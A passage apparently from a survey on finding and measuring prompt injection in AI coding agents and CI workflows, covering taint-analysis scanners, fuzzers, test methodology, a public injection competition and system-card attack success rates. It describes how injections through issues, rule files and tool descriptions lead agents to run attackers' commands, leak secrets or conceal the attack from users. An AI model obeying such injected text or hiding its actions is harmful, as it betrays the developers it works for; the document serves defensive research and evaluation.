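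Most of the gap also comes from the prompt-to-script cases, of which the other tools found none. Argus and CodeQL had no rule for tracing data through the model, so they could not have found the 393 cases where that was the only path. All the tools could in principle detect the 103 prompt-to-agent cases, and the four tools found between 66 and 78 of them. TaintAWI still does better on these cases, but its lead is much smaller than the gap in the table.

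To look for vulnerabilities that TaintAWI had missed, the researchers checked 400 findings that it had not reported, 100 from each of the four other tools. They found 13 real vulnerabilities. TaintAWI had missed these mainly because its catalogue or its list of dangerous script operations was incomplete, or because its script analysis didn't follow the data far enough.

Thirteen in 400 is a low rate, but the other tools made roughly 5,800 such reports. If the rate held across all of them, about 190 would be real cases. The number of distinct workflows would be lower, perhaps much lower, because the tools often flag the same one. Sampling these reports also can't uncover a flaw that all five tools missed. The study gives good evidence that most of TaintAWI's reports are correct, but only a rough idea of how many vulnerable workflows it overlooks.

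The sample also shows why a reviewer might prefer TaintAWI's shorter list. The other 387 reports were not vulnerabilities under the researchers' threat model, so a reviewer working through the sample would have read about 30 reports for each vulnerability.

In July 2026, after this comparison, GitHub announced a CodeQL query that detects user-provided text flowing into a model's system prompt. The query covers JavaScript and TypeScript programs, so it applies to analysing an agent's source code. GitHub announced changes for GitHub Actions workflows at the same time, but they do not include a similar query.

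### What each part of the analysis contributes

The researchers also switched off parts of TaintAWI one at a time and counted how many of the 496 confirmed cases it still found.

| Version | Reports | Confirmed cases found | Prompt-to-agent | Prompt-to-script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TaintAWI | 519 | 496 | 103 | 419 |
| Without output tracking (rule 4) | 117 | 103 | 103 | 0 |
| Without links between steps, jobs and workflows | 102 | 89 | 89 | 0 |
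| Without script analysis | 462 | 442 | 89 | 372 |
| Without guard analysis | 881 | 496 | 103 | 419 |

Without rule 4, the number of confirmed cases drops from 496 to 103. A drop is inevitable because a prompt-to-script path by definition passes through a model's output. Its size reflects how common such paths are in this set of workflows, where one action and its copied template are heavily represented. The drop would probably be smaller in a set with fewer users of ai-inference.

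The links between steps and jobs are just as necessary, because without them the analysis also misses every prompt-to-script case and 14 of the prompt-to-agent cases. A scanner that checks each step separately would therefore have found few of these cases, no matter how good its list of prompts was.

Guard analysis excludes workflows in which tainted text could reach a sink but a guard keeps outsiders from starting the run. Without it, TaintAWI reports 881 workflows instead of 519, with no additional confirmed cases. If none of the extra 362 is exploitable, precision without this check would be about 56 percent.

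Argus ignores explicit conditions of this kind. Muralee and colleagues defended that choice for ordinary code injection, where most actions were small and did no checking. It seems to have caused few false alarms there, since they confirmed code-injection flaws in 5,298 of the 5,643 workflows they reviewed by hand. In agentic workflows, such conditions are common enough that ignoring them creates many false alarms.

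### Guards that do not cover every attacker

Of the 362 guarded workflows, 306 relied only on a setting of the action, 27 only on a condition in the workflow, and 29 on both. Maintainers seldom add their own check, so the action's default matters a lot. Claude Code's action, which by default runs only for users with write access, appeared in 5,212 workflows and 13 of the confirmed cases. Google's Gemini action, which had no such restriction, appeared in only 244 workflows but 31 of the cases. The difference is large enough that the default probably helps, although projects may use the two actions for different tasks.

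This kind of guard checks who started the run, but someone else may have written the text the agent reads. GitHub warns that this check is unreliable for workflows that maintainers start by commenting on a pull request. A maintainer may approve a harmless change, and its author may then replace it before the workflow runs. TaintAWI's threat model covers outsiders who can both write the text and get past the guards, so some of the 362 may be open to an attacker who waits for a trusted user to start the run. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included such runs in its threat model and counted 4,174 exploitable workflows in a separate set of 112,568.

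The guard can also be faulty. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* describes a now-patched error in the permission check of Claude Code's action that let attackers feed untrusted text into workflows meant only for trusted input. Wang and colleagues exclude flaws in an action's own code, so TaintAWI would have counted the faulty check as effective.

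TaintAWI's threat model also leaves out attacks on shared caches that involve no agent, and its graph covers the data that a workflow passes explicitly. TaintAWI's rules would flag the path in Cline's workflow from an issue's title to an agent with a shell, because the workflow placed the title in the prompt and was open to all users. The later route through the cache to the publishing credentials is outside what Wang and colleagues describe. A reviewer who saw only the first path and the restricted token could easily have underestimated the danger.

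Injection paths are harder to find when the agent fetches the text itself. Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to put only the issue's number in the prompt and have the agent retrieve the issue with a restricted command. The text still reaches the agent, though as lower-ranking tool output, and the workflow file no longer contains the data-flow edge that TaintAWI follows. Daelman reports that when outsiders could start Claude Code's action, leaking a privileged token was almost always possible, even if Claude had gathered the text with its own tools. A workflow that follows the advice could therefore be missing from TaintAWI's reports and still be open to injection.

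## How are data flows traced in an agent's source code?

A workflow file shows which text goes into an agent's prompt, but not what the agent does with the model's reply. To find that out, a reviewer has to examine the agent's program, which reads the reply and runs the tool named in it. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can follow values through much of this process.

### Model output as an untrusted value

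*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis from what the model returns, whereas security tools for ordinary web applications usually start from what a visitor submits. The sinks are the familiar ones, such as functions that run commands, open files or query databases, but developers often trust a model's reply and pass it to these functions unchecked. TaintAWI's rules for workflows similarly treat any reply to a tainted prompt as tainted.

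A coding agent is designed to run commands, so a reviewer learns little from finding a path from the model's output to a shell. It is more useful to know which operations the output can reach and which checks it must pass first.

As with TaintAWI, treating every reply as tainted causes some over-reporting. Cheng (2026) studied how information crosses a model call and classified the placeholders through which programs insert values into prompts. Some of these values do not carry through to the reply. In files with placeholders for such values, ignoring those placeholders reduced the code a reviewer would have to trace by 15 percent on average. The reduction is modest, and misclassifying a placeholder could hide a real path.

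### How frameworks hide connections

To follow a value from one function to another, an analyser needs to know which function calls which. But in many agents, no line of code calls a tool by name. Developers who use a framework such as LangChain or CrewAI label a function as a tool, and the framework adds it to a list. When the agent runs, the program looks up the tool the model has chosen and calls it, which is known as an indirect call.

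*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with three search tools, one of which could run part of its input as code. The main program contained only a general instruction to run the selected tool, so nothing in it directly connected a user's request to the dangerous function.

An analyser that ignores indirect calls would miss this path. One that connects functions by guesswork, for instance by matching their names, will report paths that do not exist. Liu and colleagues found both problems in LLMSmith, an earlier scanner, which missed nine flaws because of indirect calls and raised some false alarms because of wrong connections.

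### TaintP2X

TaintP2X, the analyser that He and colleagues built, works in three stages. It first finds the program's model calls, using a list of 97 functions from model vendors and common libraries. Developers often wrap these functions in their own code, so TaintP2X uses a language model to identify the wrappers from the surrounding code and add them to the list.

TaintP2X then traces forward from the model's replies and backward from 236 sink functions, and keeps the paths that connect. Finally, a language model reviews these paths and discards any where the program's prompt is fixed text that no attacker can influence, or where it judges that a sanitiser makes the value safe.

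TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws, and LLMSmith found 17. Almost all of the difference comes from types of flaw that LLMSmith does not cover. Of the 22 code-injection flaws, in which a program runs attacker-influenced text as code or commands, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith found 17.

He et al. also ran TaintP2X on 4,772 public repositories. The final review by a language model cut false positives from 168 to 36, which raised the share of correct reports from 36 to 68 percent, but it also cut correct reports from 95 to 78. They count only four real paths as wrongly discarded, although correct reports fell by 17.

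The researchers found 101 paths in 75 repositories and reported 40 to the developers, who confirmed seven and fixed five. Some of the other 33 may also be real, since maintainers may not have replied. The researchers did not report the remaining 61, mainly because the project had already documented the problem, the possible harm was small, or the path was in test or demonstration code.

Two of their case studies show that a path can be unsafe even when it includes a check. One component of ComfyUI, a tool for building visual workflows, runs model-written code after comparing it with a list of forbidden functions. The list was incomplete, and the researchers could still write a file on the host computer. The coding agent gpt-engineer had a check meant to keep its edits in one folder, but they got it to write outside that folder.

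TaintP2X supports only Python. It can also lose track of values when a program loads modules or generates code while running, which He and colleagues say is common in applications of this kind.

### Agent Audit's four stages

Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, present a scanner that is fast enough to run on every change to an agent's code. It took 0.87 seconds to scan about 22,000 lines of Python. Its taint analysis has four stages:

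1. Mark the sources, which include a function's parameters, replies from model calls and data from web requests.
2. Build a graph of how values move through the function.
3. Look for sanitisers, such as functions that make text safe to include in a shell command. If there is one, multiply the finding's confidence score by 0.20.
4. Search the graph for a route from a source to a sink, such as a function that runs code or queries a database.

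Agent Audit recognises 12 ways of registering a tool. A finding inside a registered tool starts with a confidence score of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function, because a tool's input often comes from a model. The scanner hides findings that score below 0.30. A single sanitiser lowers the score of a finding in a tool to 0.18, which hides the finding unless something else raises its score. Agent Audit counts a type check as a sanitiser, but a value confirmed to be text can still be harmful, so this rule could hide a dangerous data flow.

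The researchers tested Agent Audit on a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known flaws. It found 40 of them and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 flaws respectively and raised no false alarms. The published figures for Bandit account for only 37 of the 42 flaws, so the comparison with Bandit is approximate.

Better data-flow tracing explains only part of the difference between Agent Audit's and Semgrep's results. Twenty-two of the benchmark's 42 flaws were exposed credentials or unsafe MCP configurations, which Agent Audit detects with separate scanners. Semgrep found one of these 22 flaws and nine of the other 20. Zhang and colleagues built both Agent Audit and the benchmark, so the tool may do less well on code they did not select.

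Agent Audit follows values only within a single function, while TaintP2X also follows them between functions. If a tool passes its input to a helper function that runs it as a command, Agent Audit's taint analysis cannot trace the whole path. For TypeScript and JavaScript, Agent Audit only matches text patterns, which is a serious limitation for a team whose coding agent is written in those languages.

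### Confirming paths with test runs

Some testing tools use static analysis to choose what to test, then run the agent to see whether the suspected path works. *AgentFuzz* (Liu and colleagues) does this for individual dangerous function calls, and *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) does it for sequences of the agent's tools. For example, an agent might search for a patch, download it, save it to a file and run the file, which could execute a stranger's code.

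In both systems, a language model writes test requests. The software monitors the agent's actions and revises requests that do not reach the target. It records a flaw only if test data influences the sink during a run.

| | AgentFuzz | ChainFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents tested | 20 | 20, with 998 tools |
| Targets from static analysis | 828 places where the code calls a sink | 2,388 possible tool chains |
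| Confirmed flaws | 34, in 14 agents | 365, in 19 agents |
| False positives | None, compared with 332 for LLMSmith on the same agents | 17 of 200 sampled chains had a wrong connection before any test run |
| Total running time | 69 hours of processor time | 68 hours |

LLMSmith reported 332 false positives and only 10 real flaws on these agents, so a reviewer would have had to check about 34 reports to find each real flaw. AgentFuzz had no false positives because it reports a path only after making it work in a test run. The test runs do not explain all the additional flaws that AgentFuzz found, however. Of the 25 that LLMSmith missed, 16 involved sinks that were not on its short list, and a longer list might have caught some of them.

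AgentFuzz also misses some flaws. Liu and colleagues examined 83 of the calls it had not reported and found one vulnerability, in which the agent stored text from one request and used it unsafely in the next. One case is too few to estimate how many others it misses.

Having to run the agent is another limitation. In a comparison by He and colleagues, AgentFuzz could analyse only 12 of the 35 known flaws, often because it did not support the software. It found seven of those 12, while TaintP2X found 10. A reviewer who can get an agent running might use both methods, since the static analyser covers more code and the test run gives stronger evidence for each flaw it finds.

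ChainFuzzer's total is about ten times AgentFuzz's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the studies tested different sets of agents and counted different things. ChainFuzzer's 365 flaws end in at most 199 tools, so many share a final tool, and repairing that tool could remove several flaws. Still, 302 of the 365 needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed most of them.

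In AgentFuzz's tests of agents with web services, the attacker is a user who types requests to the agent. The user of a coding agent is usually a developer whom the project trusts, so a reviewer has to check separately whether an issue or a web page could supply the same input. ChainFuzzer covers both user requests and retrieved content. In 140 of its confirmed flaws, the test data came from content that the agent retrieved, as in an indirect prompt injection.

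*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) similarly combines code analysis with generated requests to find denial-of-service flaws. Its system, AgentDoS, found 36 flaws that could make an agent use up its resources, across 16 of 20 agents.

### An operation, a dependency and a vulnerability

These tools count different things, so their totals are easy to misread. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence. A *sensitive operation* is code that could affect security, such as by running a command. A *traced dependency* adds evidence that a value from an agent-facing input may influence the operation. A *vulnerability* also requires that an attacker can control the value, that the guards fail, and that the deployed agent has enough access to cause harm.

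Cui illustrates the difference with three tools that contain the same operation for running a command.

| What happens to the tool's input | Is there a sensitive operation? | Is there a traced dependency? | What a reviewer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| It goes into the command | Yes | Yes | Who can control the input, and what the command can reach |
| The program overwrites it with a fixed value first | Yes | No | Whether any other input can affect the command |
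| The program checks it against an allowlist, then uses it in the command | Yes | Yes, with a possible guard | Whether the allowlist excludes every harmful value |

A scanner that searches only for the operation would report all three tools the same way. Even the first tool may not be vulnerable, since a coding agent may need to run commands and may do so in a sandbox that contains nothing of value.

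Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, records this evidence for each sensitive operation. It traces backward from the operation to an agent-facing input, stops if the program overwrites the value, and looks for possible guards. It labels connections in its graphs with terms such as "may depend on" and "may guard", because the analysis does not prove that an attacker can use the path or that the guard works.

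AgentSecGraph listed 23,866 candidate operations in 67 repositories of agent software. It found evidence of a dependency for 9,821 of them (41.15 percent) and evidence of a possible guard for 3,075. The run took 51 minutes on a laptop.

The other 59 percent are not necessarily safe, because AgentSecGraph follows values only locally and is weaker on TypeScript and JavaScript than on Python. It found dependencies for 84 percent of the operations that write files but only 2 percent of those that control a browser. Cui attributes such differences to the analyser and the way people wrote this code, and warns against reading them as differences in risk. AgentSecGraph also identified framework-specific connections, such as tool registrations, for only 3 percent of the operations.

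In a separate part of the study, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was a possible vulnerability pending disclosure, and the other 20 were guarded and did not qualify as vulnerabilities under the tested conditions.

The one vulnerability found among the 22 sensitive behaviours can't be used to estimate how common vulnerabilities are among such behaviours or among the 9,821 traced dependencies, because the 22 cases are not a random sample. Cui selected them for targeted reproduction, partly with the help of language models that suggested which candidates to inspect first, and included only behaviours that could be reproduced. The true rate could be much higher or lower. The 20 guarded cases do show that an agent-facing value can reach a powerful operation without creating a vulnerability.

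Cui also measured how much relevant information different reports preserve. Across nine cases, AgentSecGraph's graphs kept 41 of 45 pieces of information, such as the source of a value or the presence of a guard, while reports that named only the operation kept nine. This test is weak because such reports necessarily omit the other four kinds of information. The study did not measure how many vulnerabilities AgentSecGraph would find or miss.

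### What the code does not show

**Deployment permissions.** The same program might run in an empty container or on a laptop with credentials for a company's servers. AgentSecGraph found no explicit information about privileges for any of its 23,866 operations. Agent Audit can fill part of this gap by checking configuration files for overly broad file access or passwordless administrator rights, but the configuration in a repository may differ from the one a team uses. Liu and colleagues point out that even in a container, an attacker who can run code may still be able to steal the key that the agent uses to pay for model calls.

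When an agent uses an MCP server, its program contains the call to the server but often not the code that carries out the request. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) classes 81 percent of 53 reported MCP server vulnerabilities as taint-style, meaning that untrusted input reached a sensitive operation. Analysing only the agent's program would miss the part of that path inside the server.

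Tool descriptions rarely fill this gap. Shi and colleagues examined 1,856 tools and found that 65 percent of the descriptions stated only the basic function, while 7 percent included security guidance. One tool was described as converting web pages to Markdown, a simple text format, with no mention that it could also request pages from the server's internal network. The maintainers added a filter, but a user later pointed out that it was inadequate.

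Liu and colleagues eventually exploited all 34 flaws that AgentFuzz found, but in 14 cases they first had to overcome the agent's instructions or the model's refusal to do something harmful. These tests used GPT-4o, an old model. A newer one might refuse more often, but the path in the code would be the same.

Shi and colleagues changed a model's behaviour without changing the vulnerable code by adding security guidance to tool descriptions and having the model review its own tool calls before running them. In a test with 792 malicious prompts, the attack success rate was then 0.13 percent. A static analyser would still find the same unsafe path inside the server, and it should, because a different model or a better attack might get through.

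An agent's logs can supply some of the missing evidence. *Ghost in the Agent* describes NeuroTaint, which examines logs after a run and tries to determine whether untrusted text influenced a sensitive action. It first compares meanings, so it can recognise text the model has reworded. If it finds no match, it replaces the untrusted text with something neutral and assesses whether the agent would still have taken the action. It also tracks stored text, so it can connect a document the agent saved in one session with a report the agent wrote days later.

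On its developers' own benchmark, NeuroTaint found 94 percent of the influences present, and 92 percent of the influences it reported were real. It needs detailed logs, including the model's intermediate reasoning, which some model vendors may not provide. It also covers only recorded runs, whereas static analysis can find a dangerous path that no agent has yet taken.

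## How do controlled tests measure whether an injection works?

Reading an agent's code cannot show whether the model will follow instructions in untrusted text, so reviewers also run controlled tests. One successful injection proves that the attack can work, but estimating how often it works is much harder.

### The parts of a sound test

The test needs an isolated environment because a successful attack does real damage. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran coding editors on a virtual machine and tested them with injected instructions to do things like create new user accounts.

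The agent also needs a legitimate task, since an injection normally has to compete with what the user asked for. In most of their tests, Liu and colleagues asked the editor to refactor a project according to its coding rules.

The tester places the injection at one marked entry point. If they changed an issue and a README at the same time, they couldn't tell which one needed a guard.

The tester defines the harmful outcome before the run. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which the harmful actions resembled the agent's real work. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might insert a backdoor. This is a more demanding test than injecting a plainly unrelated request, which a model may recognise more easily.

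The tester has to compare a run with the injection to a run without it, which shows what the agent does anyway. In the MCPHunt tests, agents often copied planted secrets with no attacker involved, so a leaked secret does not prove that an injection caused the leak.

The last part is a measure of ordinary task performance, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added security instructions to coding agents' prompts and then gave the agents 731 ordinary programming tasks. On average, the agents refused 0.14 percent of the tasks on safety grounds. The researchers did not measure whether the agents completed the tasks, so they could not tell whether the instructions made the agents' code worse.

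### Judging success from system state or with another model

The most direct evidence that an injection worked is in the state of the system, such as a logged command, a changed file or a request that reached a test server. A program can check for this evidence in the same way after every run.

The check still requires judgement about what counts as a success. Liu and colleagues compared the commands an editor ran with the commands each injection was meant to produce. Their generous rule allowed equivalent commands and counted a success if at least a fifth of the expected command matched, or if any smaller match went beyond routine setup. Two reviewers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that the program had classified 99.1 percent of them correctly. They also found that 89.6 percent of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. Counting only complete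 attacks would therefore lower a success rate of 84 percent to about 75 percent.

A generous rule might also count normal work as a successful attack, since coding editors routinely search for files and create folders. A smaller trial suggests this was rare. When the researchers removed most of the wording that made 20 of the injected tasks seem necessary, the editor carried out one of them in one version and none in another. If the program had been counting normal work as attacks, it would have kept reporting successes.

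Some outcomes, such as whether an agent hides an attack from its user, leave no clear trace in the system. To test for this, Dziemian and colleagues had a second model read the agent's final message and score it from 0 to 10 on each criterion. An attack passed the model judge if every score was above 7, a threshold the researchers based on earlier competitions and did not tune on the new data. In 32 of their 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass both the model judge and a programmatic check of the agent's actions.

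Counting an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the harmful action and the attempt also passes the model judge's check lowers the success rate considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about 53 percent of those also passed the judge's check, which gives the published rate of 8.5 percent. The most robust models carried out the harmful action in 1 to 3 percent of attempts, and between a quarter and a half of those passed the check.

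Which figure a reviewer should use depends on who would see the agent's final message. If the message honestly reports an unwanted command, a developer who reads it may be able to limit the damage. In an automated workflow, the message may go unread, so the rate of harmful actions is more relevant.

A model judge can also make mistakes, and an attacker may control the agent whose output it reads. When the harm is a command, a write or a network request, checking the system for that action is more reliable than using a model judge. A model judge is useful for questions such as whether a summary misleads its reader.

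### Fixed test sets

A fixed test set gives every agent the same injections. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both from 2024, are early test sets for agents that use tools. AgentDojo tests how vulnerable an agent is to indirect injection, and InjecAgent sorts its attacks by the type of harm. Dziemian and colleagues point out that neither covers coding agents or receives regular updates.

Liu and colleagues built AIShellJack, a framework that tests coding editors with a fixed set of 314 cases. The cases cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Each injection is meant to make the editor run a command taken from an existing library of security tests. The researchers described each command in neutral language and put the description in a file of coding rules, the kind of file developers often download from strangers.

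The tests used Cursor and GitHub Copilot with models from mid-2025. The researchers turned off the editors' approval requests, gave each run three minutes, and ran each test once.

In Cursor's automatic mode, which chooses the model itself, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9 to 84.1 percent across five projects. On one of those projects, the researchers also compared editors and models:

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
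|---|---|---|
| Chosen by Cursor | 83.4% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Both models followed fewer injections in Copilot than in Cursor. Gemini was more vulnerable than the other model in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot. The injection success rate measured for a model in one harness therefore does not apply to another, even when the injections are the same.

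Because approval was turned off, these rates measure how often an editor runs an injected command when nothing outside the model stops it, not how often a developer would approve the command.

With weaker wording, the injection almost stopped working in the 20 test cases. When the researchers only moved the injected text or rephrased it slightly, the same cases succeeded 17 and 19 times. Changing the user's request also made little difference, as the injection succeeded 15 to 19 times with each of five versions. If the researchers had started with the weaker wording, they might have concluded that Cursor was almost immune.

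### Adaptive testing

In adaptive testing, the tester revises an attempt after it fails, as a determined attacker would. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 8 agent frameworks and 13 models in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, and found that injections revised in this way did substantially better than fixed wording. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

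Fixed sets of attacks are useful for checking whether an update has made an agent worse, because the test stays the same. But a low attack success rate may only mean that the developer has trained the model on similar attacks.

A tester can also adapt an attack to a particular product, as Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) did for Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*. They assumed that the developer had connected the agent to an external tool the attacker controlled. In the first phase, they used copies of the agents to recover hidden instructions and descriptions of built-in tools. Their method recovered more of this text than existing methods did on 18 of the 25 combinations of agent and model they tried.

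In the second phase, the researchers used what they had learned to write injections for each agent, and delivered them through the external tool's description and results. The injections led all six agents to run the attacker's commands, in every combination of agent and model tested in this phase. This is strong evidence that the problem affected more than one vendor. Individual attempts may still have failed, and the attack required the developer to connect a hostile tool first.

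In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined the harness as closely as the model. They recorded the messages between eight coding agents and their models, triggered the agents' tools with prompts from AgentDojo and other sources, and reverse-engineered the software where they could. They withheld the agents' names because the vendors were still handling the reports.

The researchers found 15 security issues, including file tools that reached outside the project folder. They combined these issues to get five of the eight agents to run arbitrary commands and four to send out data from anywhere on the user's machine. Both attacks worked with the agents' default settings and without the user approving anything.

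AIShellJack's testers had turned off approval, so a vendor could argue that the default settings would have stopped the attacks. In five of the eight agents that Lee and colleagues tested, the default settings did not stop their attacks. But some of these attacks assume that the attacker controls files in the developer's project, which a stranger with a GitHub account usually doesn't. *Takedown* also counts agents rather than attempts, so it doesn't estimate how often an attack would work.

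### The public competition

A competition lets hundreds of people adapt their attacks at once. The security company Gray Swan held the first round of its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in late 2025, with scenarios designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also took part. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks and succeeded 8,648 times.

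Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents. The organisers copied real open-source repositories and prepared conversations based on records of real coding sessions. Participants could write text in one place that an attacker might plausibly control, such as a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The agent then had one turn, in which it could use several tools.

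All 13 models were vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, the rate was 2.51 percent in coding scenarios, 3.13 percent when agents operated a graphical interface, and 4.82 percent for other tool use. The researchers suggest that the rate was lowest in coding scenarios because these may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

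These percentages are shares of all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging. About 3.2 percent of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submissions. Participants presumably submitted the attempts that looked promising, so the second rate reflects their judgement more than the models' vulnerability.

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 percent of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. The scenario count is more worrying for a project that has to protect one particular workflow.

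Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation. This seems too strong, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants heavily influenced the results. An expert could well succeed more often than average, even with less information.

The researchers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Many failed, even against the model they had originally worked on. A reviewer who sees an injection fail once therefore has only weak evidence that it doesn't work.

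The reruns also show that results from a fixed test set depend on which models its attacks were collected against. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks collected against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. A set built from attacks on weak models would make Opus 4.5 look nearly perfect. The 95 attacks that the organisers released publicly have this limitation, since all of them worked on Qwen and none worked on the closed models.

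The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses. The bounty should give a better idea of how complete products behave than tests of a model in a prepared conversation.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker who can file one issue can usually file another. Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The probability that it fails is 1 − *p*, so if attempts are independent, the probability that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

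1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1 percent and *k* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. It passes 50 percent at the 69th attempt and reaches 95 percent at the 299th. *k* counts only hostile attempts, so a project that processes thousands of issues a year but receives no attacks has *k* = 0.

A run of failures doesn't show that an injection never works. By the same formula, an injection with a true success rate of 1 percent still has a 13 percent chance of failing 200 independent attempts in a row.

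Real attempts are often not independent. For example, VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. With that value of *p*, the formula gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success within 20 attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6 percent after 200.

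The competition shows a similar gap. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. At 0.5 percent per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 80 percent of scenarios, but the actual figure was 35 percent.

The most likely explanation is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, and attempts succeed half the time in two of them and never in the other 98. The average success rate is 1 percent, as in the earlier example. But after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded at least once in only the two weak scenarios, or 2 percent of the total instead of 63 percent. Uneven effort in the competition would have had a similar effect, because many attempts went to the same scenarios.

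Attempts can also resemble one another. In the competition, 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. A model that resists one of them will probably resist the next, so a tester learns less from trying both than from trying two unrelated attacks.

An attacker who learns from each attempt, however, may raise *p* over time, and the formula then underestimates the danger. In the competition, successes against some models began to rise faster after several thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found a method they could reuse. Measuring success after many attempts is therefore safer than calculating it from the success rate for one.

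### Results for recent models

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany new models. One system card from Anthropic covers several kinds of test, with separate sections on external testers and adaptive attackers. The section on adaptive attackers includes a live bug bounty and a part on coding.

The table also draws on *Section 8*, which summarises Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview. For later cards, it uses accounts by the consultancy Digital Applied and the news outlets The Decoder and TechRepublic. The first four rows are for coding.

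| Model and date | Test | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Coding, automated attacker, one attempt | 0.03%, or 0% with extended thinking | *Section 8* |
| Claude Opus 4.8, in a card from June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied (2026) |
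| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The same test as for Opus 4.8 | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's indirect injections, automated attacker | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

The rates for coding are low, and much lower than those AIShellJack recorded in 2025. Models have probably become more resistant. Claude Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the same test, and Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's test was lower than the 5.5 percent recorded for Opus 4.8. But 0.41 percent is still too high for a reviewer to rely on the model alone. If that is the rate per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

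A model's low failure rate on direct injection is weak evidence that a coding agent built on it is secure. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find injection weaknesses, and that its failure rate on indirect attacks was about 75 times higher.

None of these figures are for the newest models. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and Anthropic announced its latest models in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A reviewer should look up the system card for the model the agent uses, then check how closely the developer's test resembles the team's setup.

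### Why rates from different tests cannot be ranked

AIShellJack's highest success rate was 84 percent, and the competition's rate for coding was 2.51 percent. These rates aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different models and methods. AIShellJack put its injections in files that editors treat as instructions, while the competition used places such as comments and pull requests. AIShellJack also counted a partly executed command as a success, while most of the competition's scenarios also required the agent to conceal what it had done.

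"Attack success rate" can refer to different measurements. Wu and colleagues report that their security instructions lowered the rate at which agents carried out harmful actions from 67.4 to 43.6 percent. In their tests, the harmful instruction was the task itself, so these figures measure how often agents complied with harmful requests, not how often they would follow instructions in a third party's text while working for a user.

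Comparing results across a single developer's system cards can also be misleading. The success rate of attacks in Claude's coding tests rose from 0 percent for Opus 4.6 to 2.09 percent for the later Opus 4.8. The newer model could have been less robust, or Anthropic could have used a stronger attacker or harder scenarios, and the two rates aren't enough to determine which.

Comparing results within one test is much safer than comparing them across tests, if the testers used the same injections, permissions, number of attempts and rule for success. For example, Anthropic places Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests. A team choosing between two agents would learn more by running both through one small test of its own workflow than by comparing their published rates.

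## Do simulation and static analysis predict what happens in a live system?

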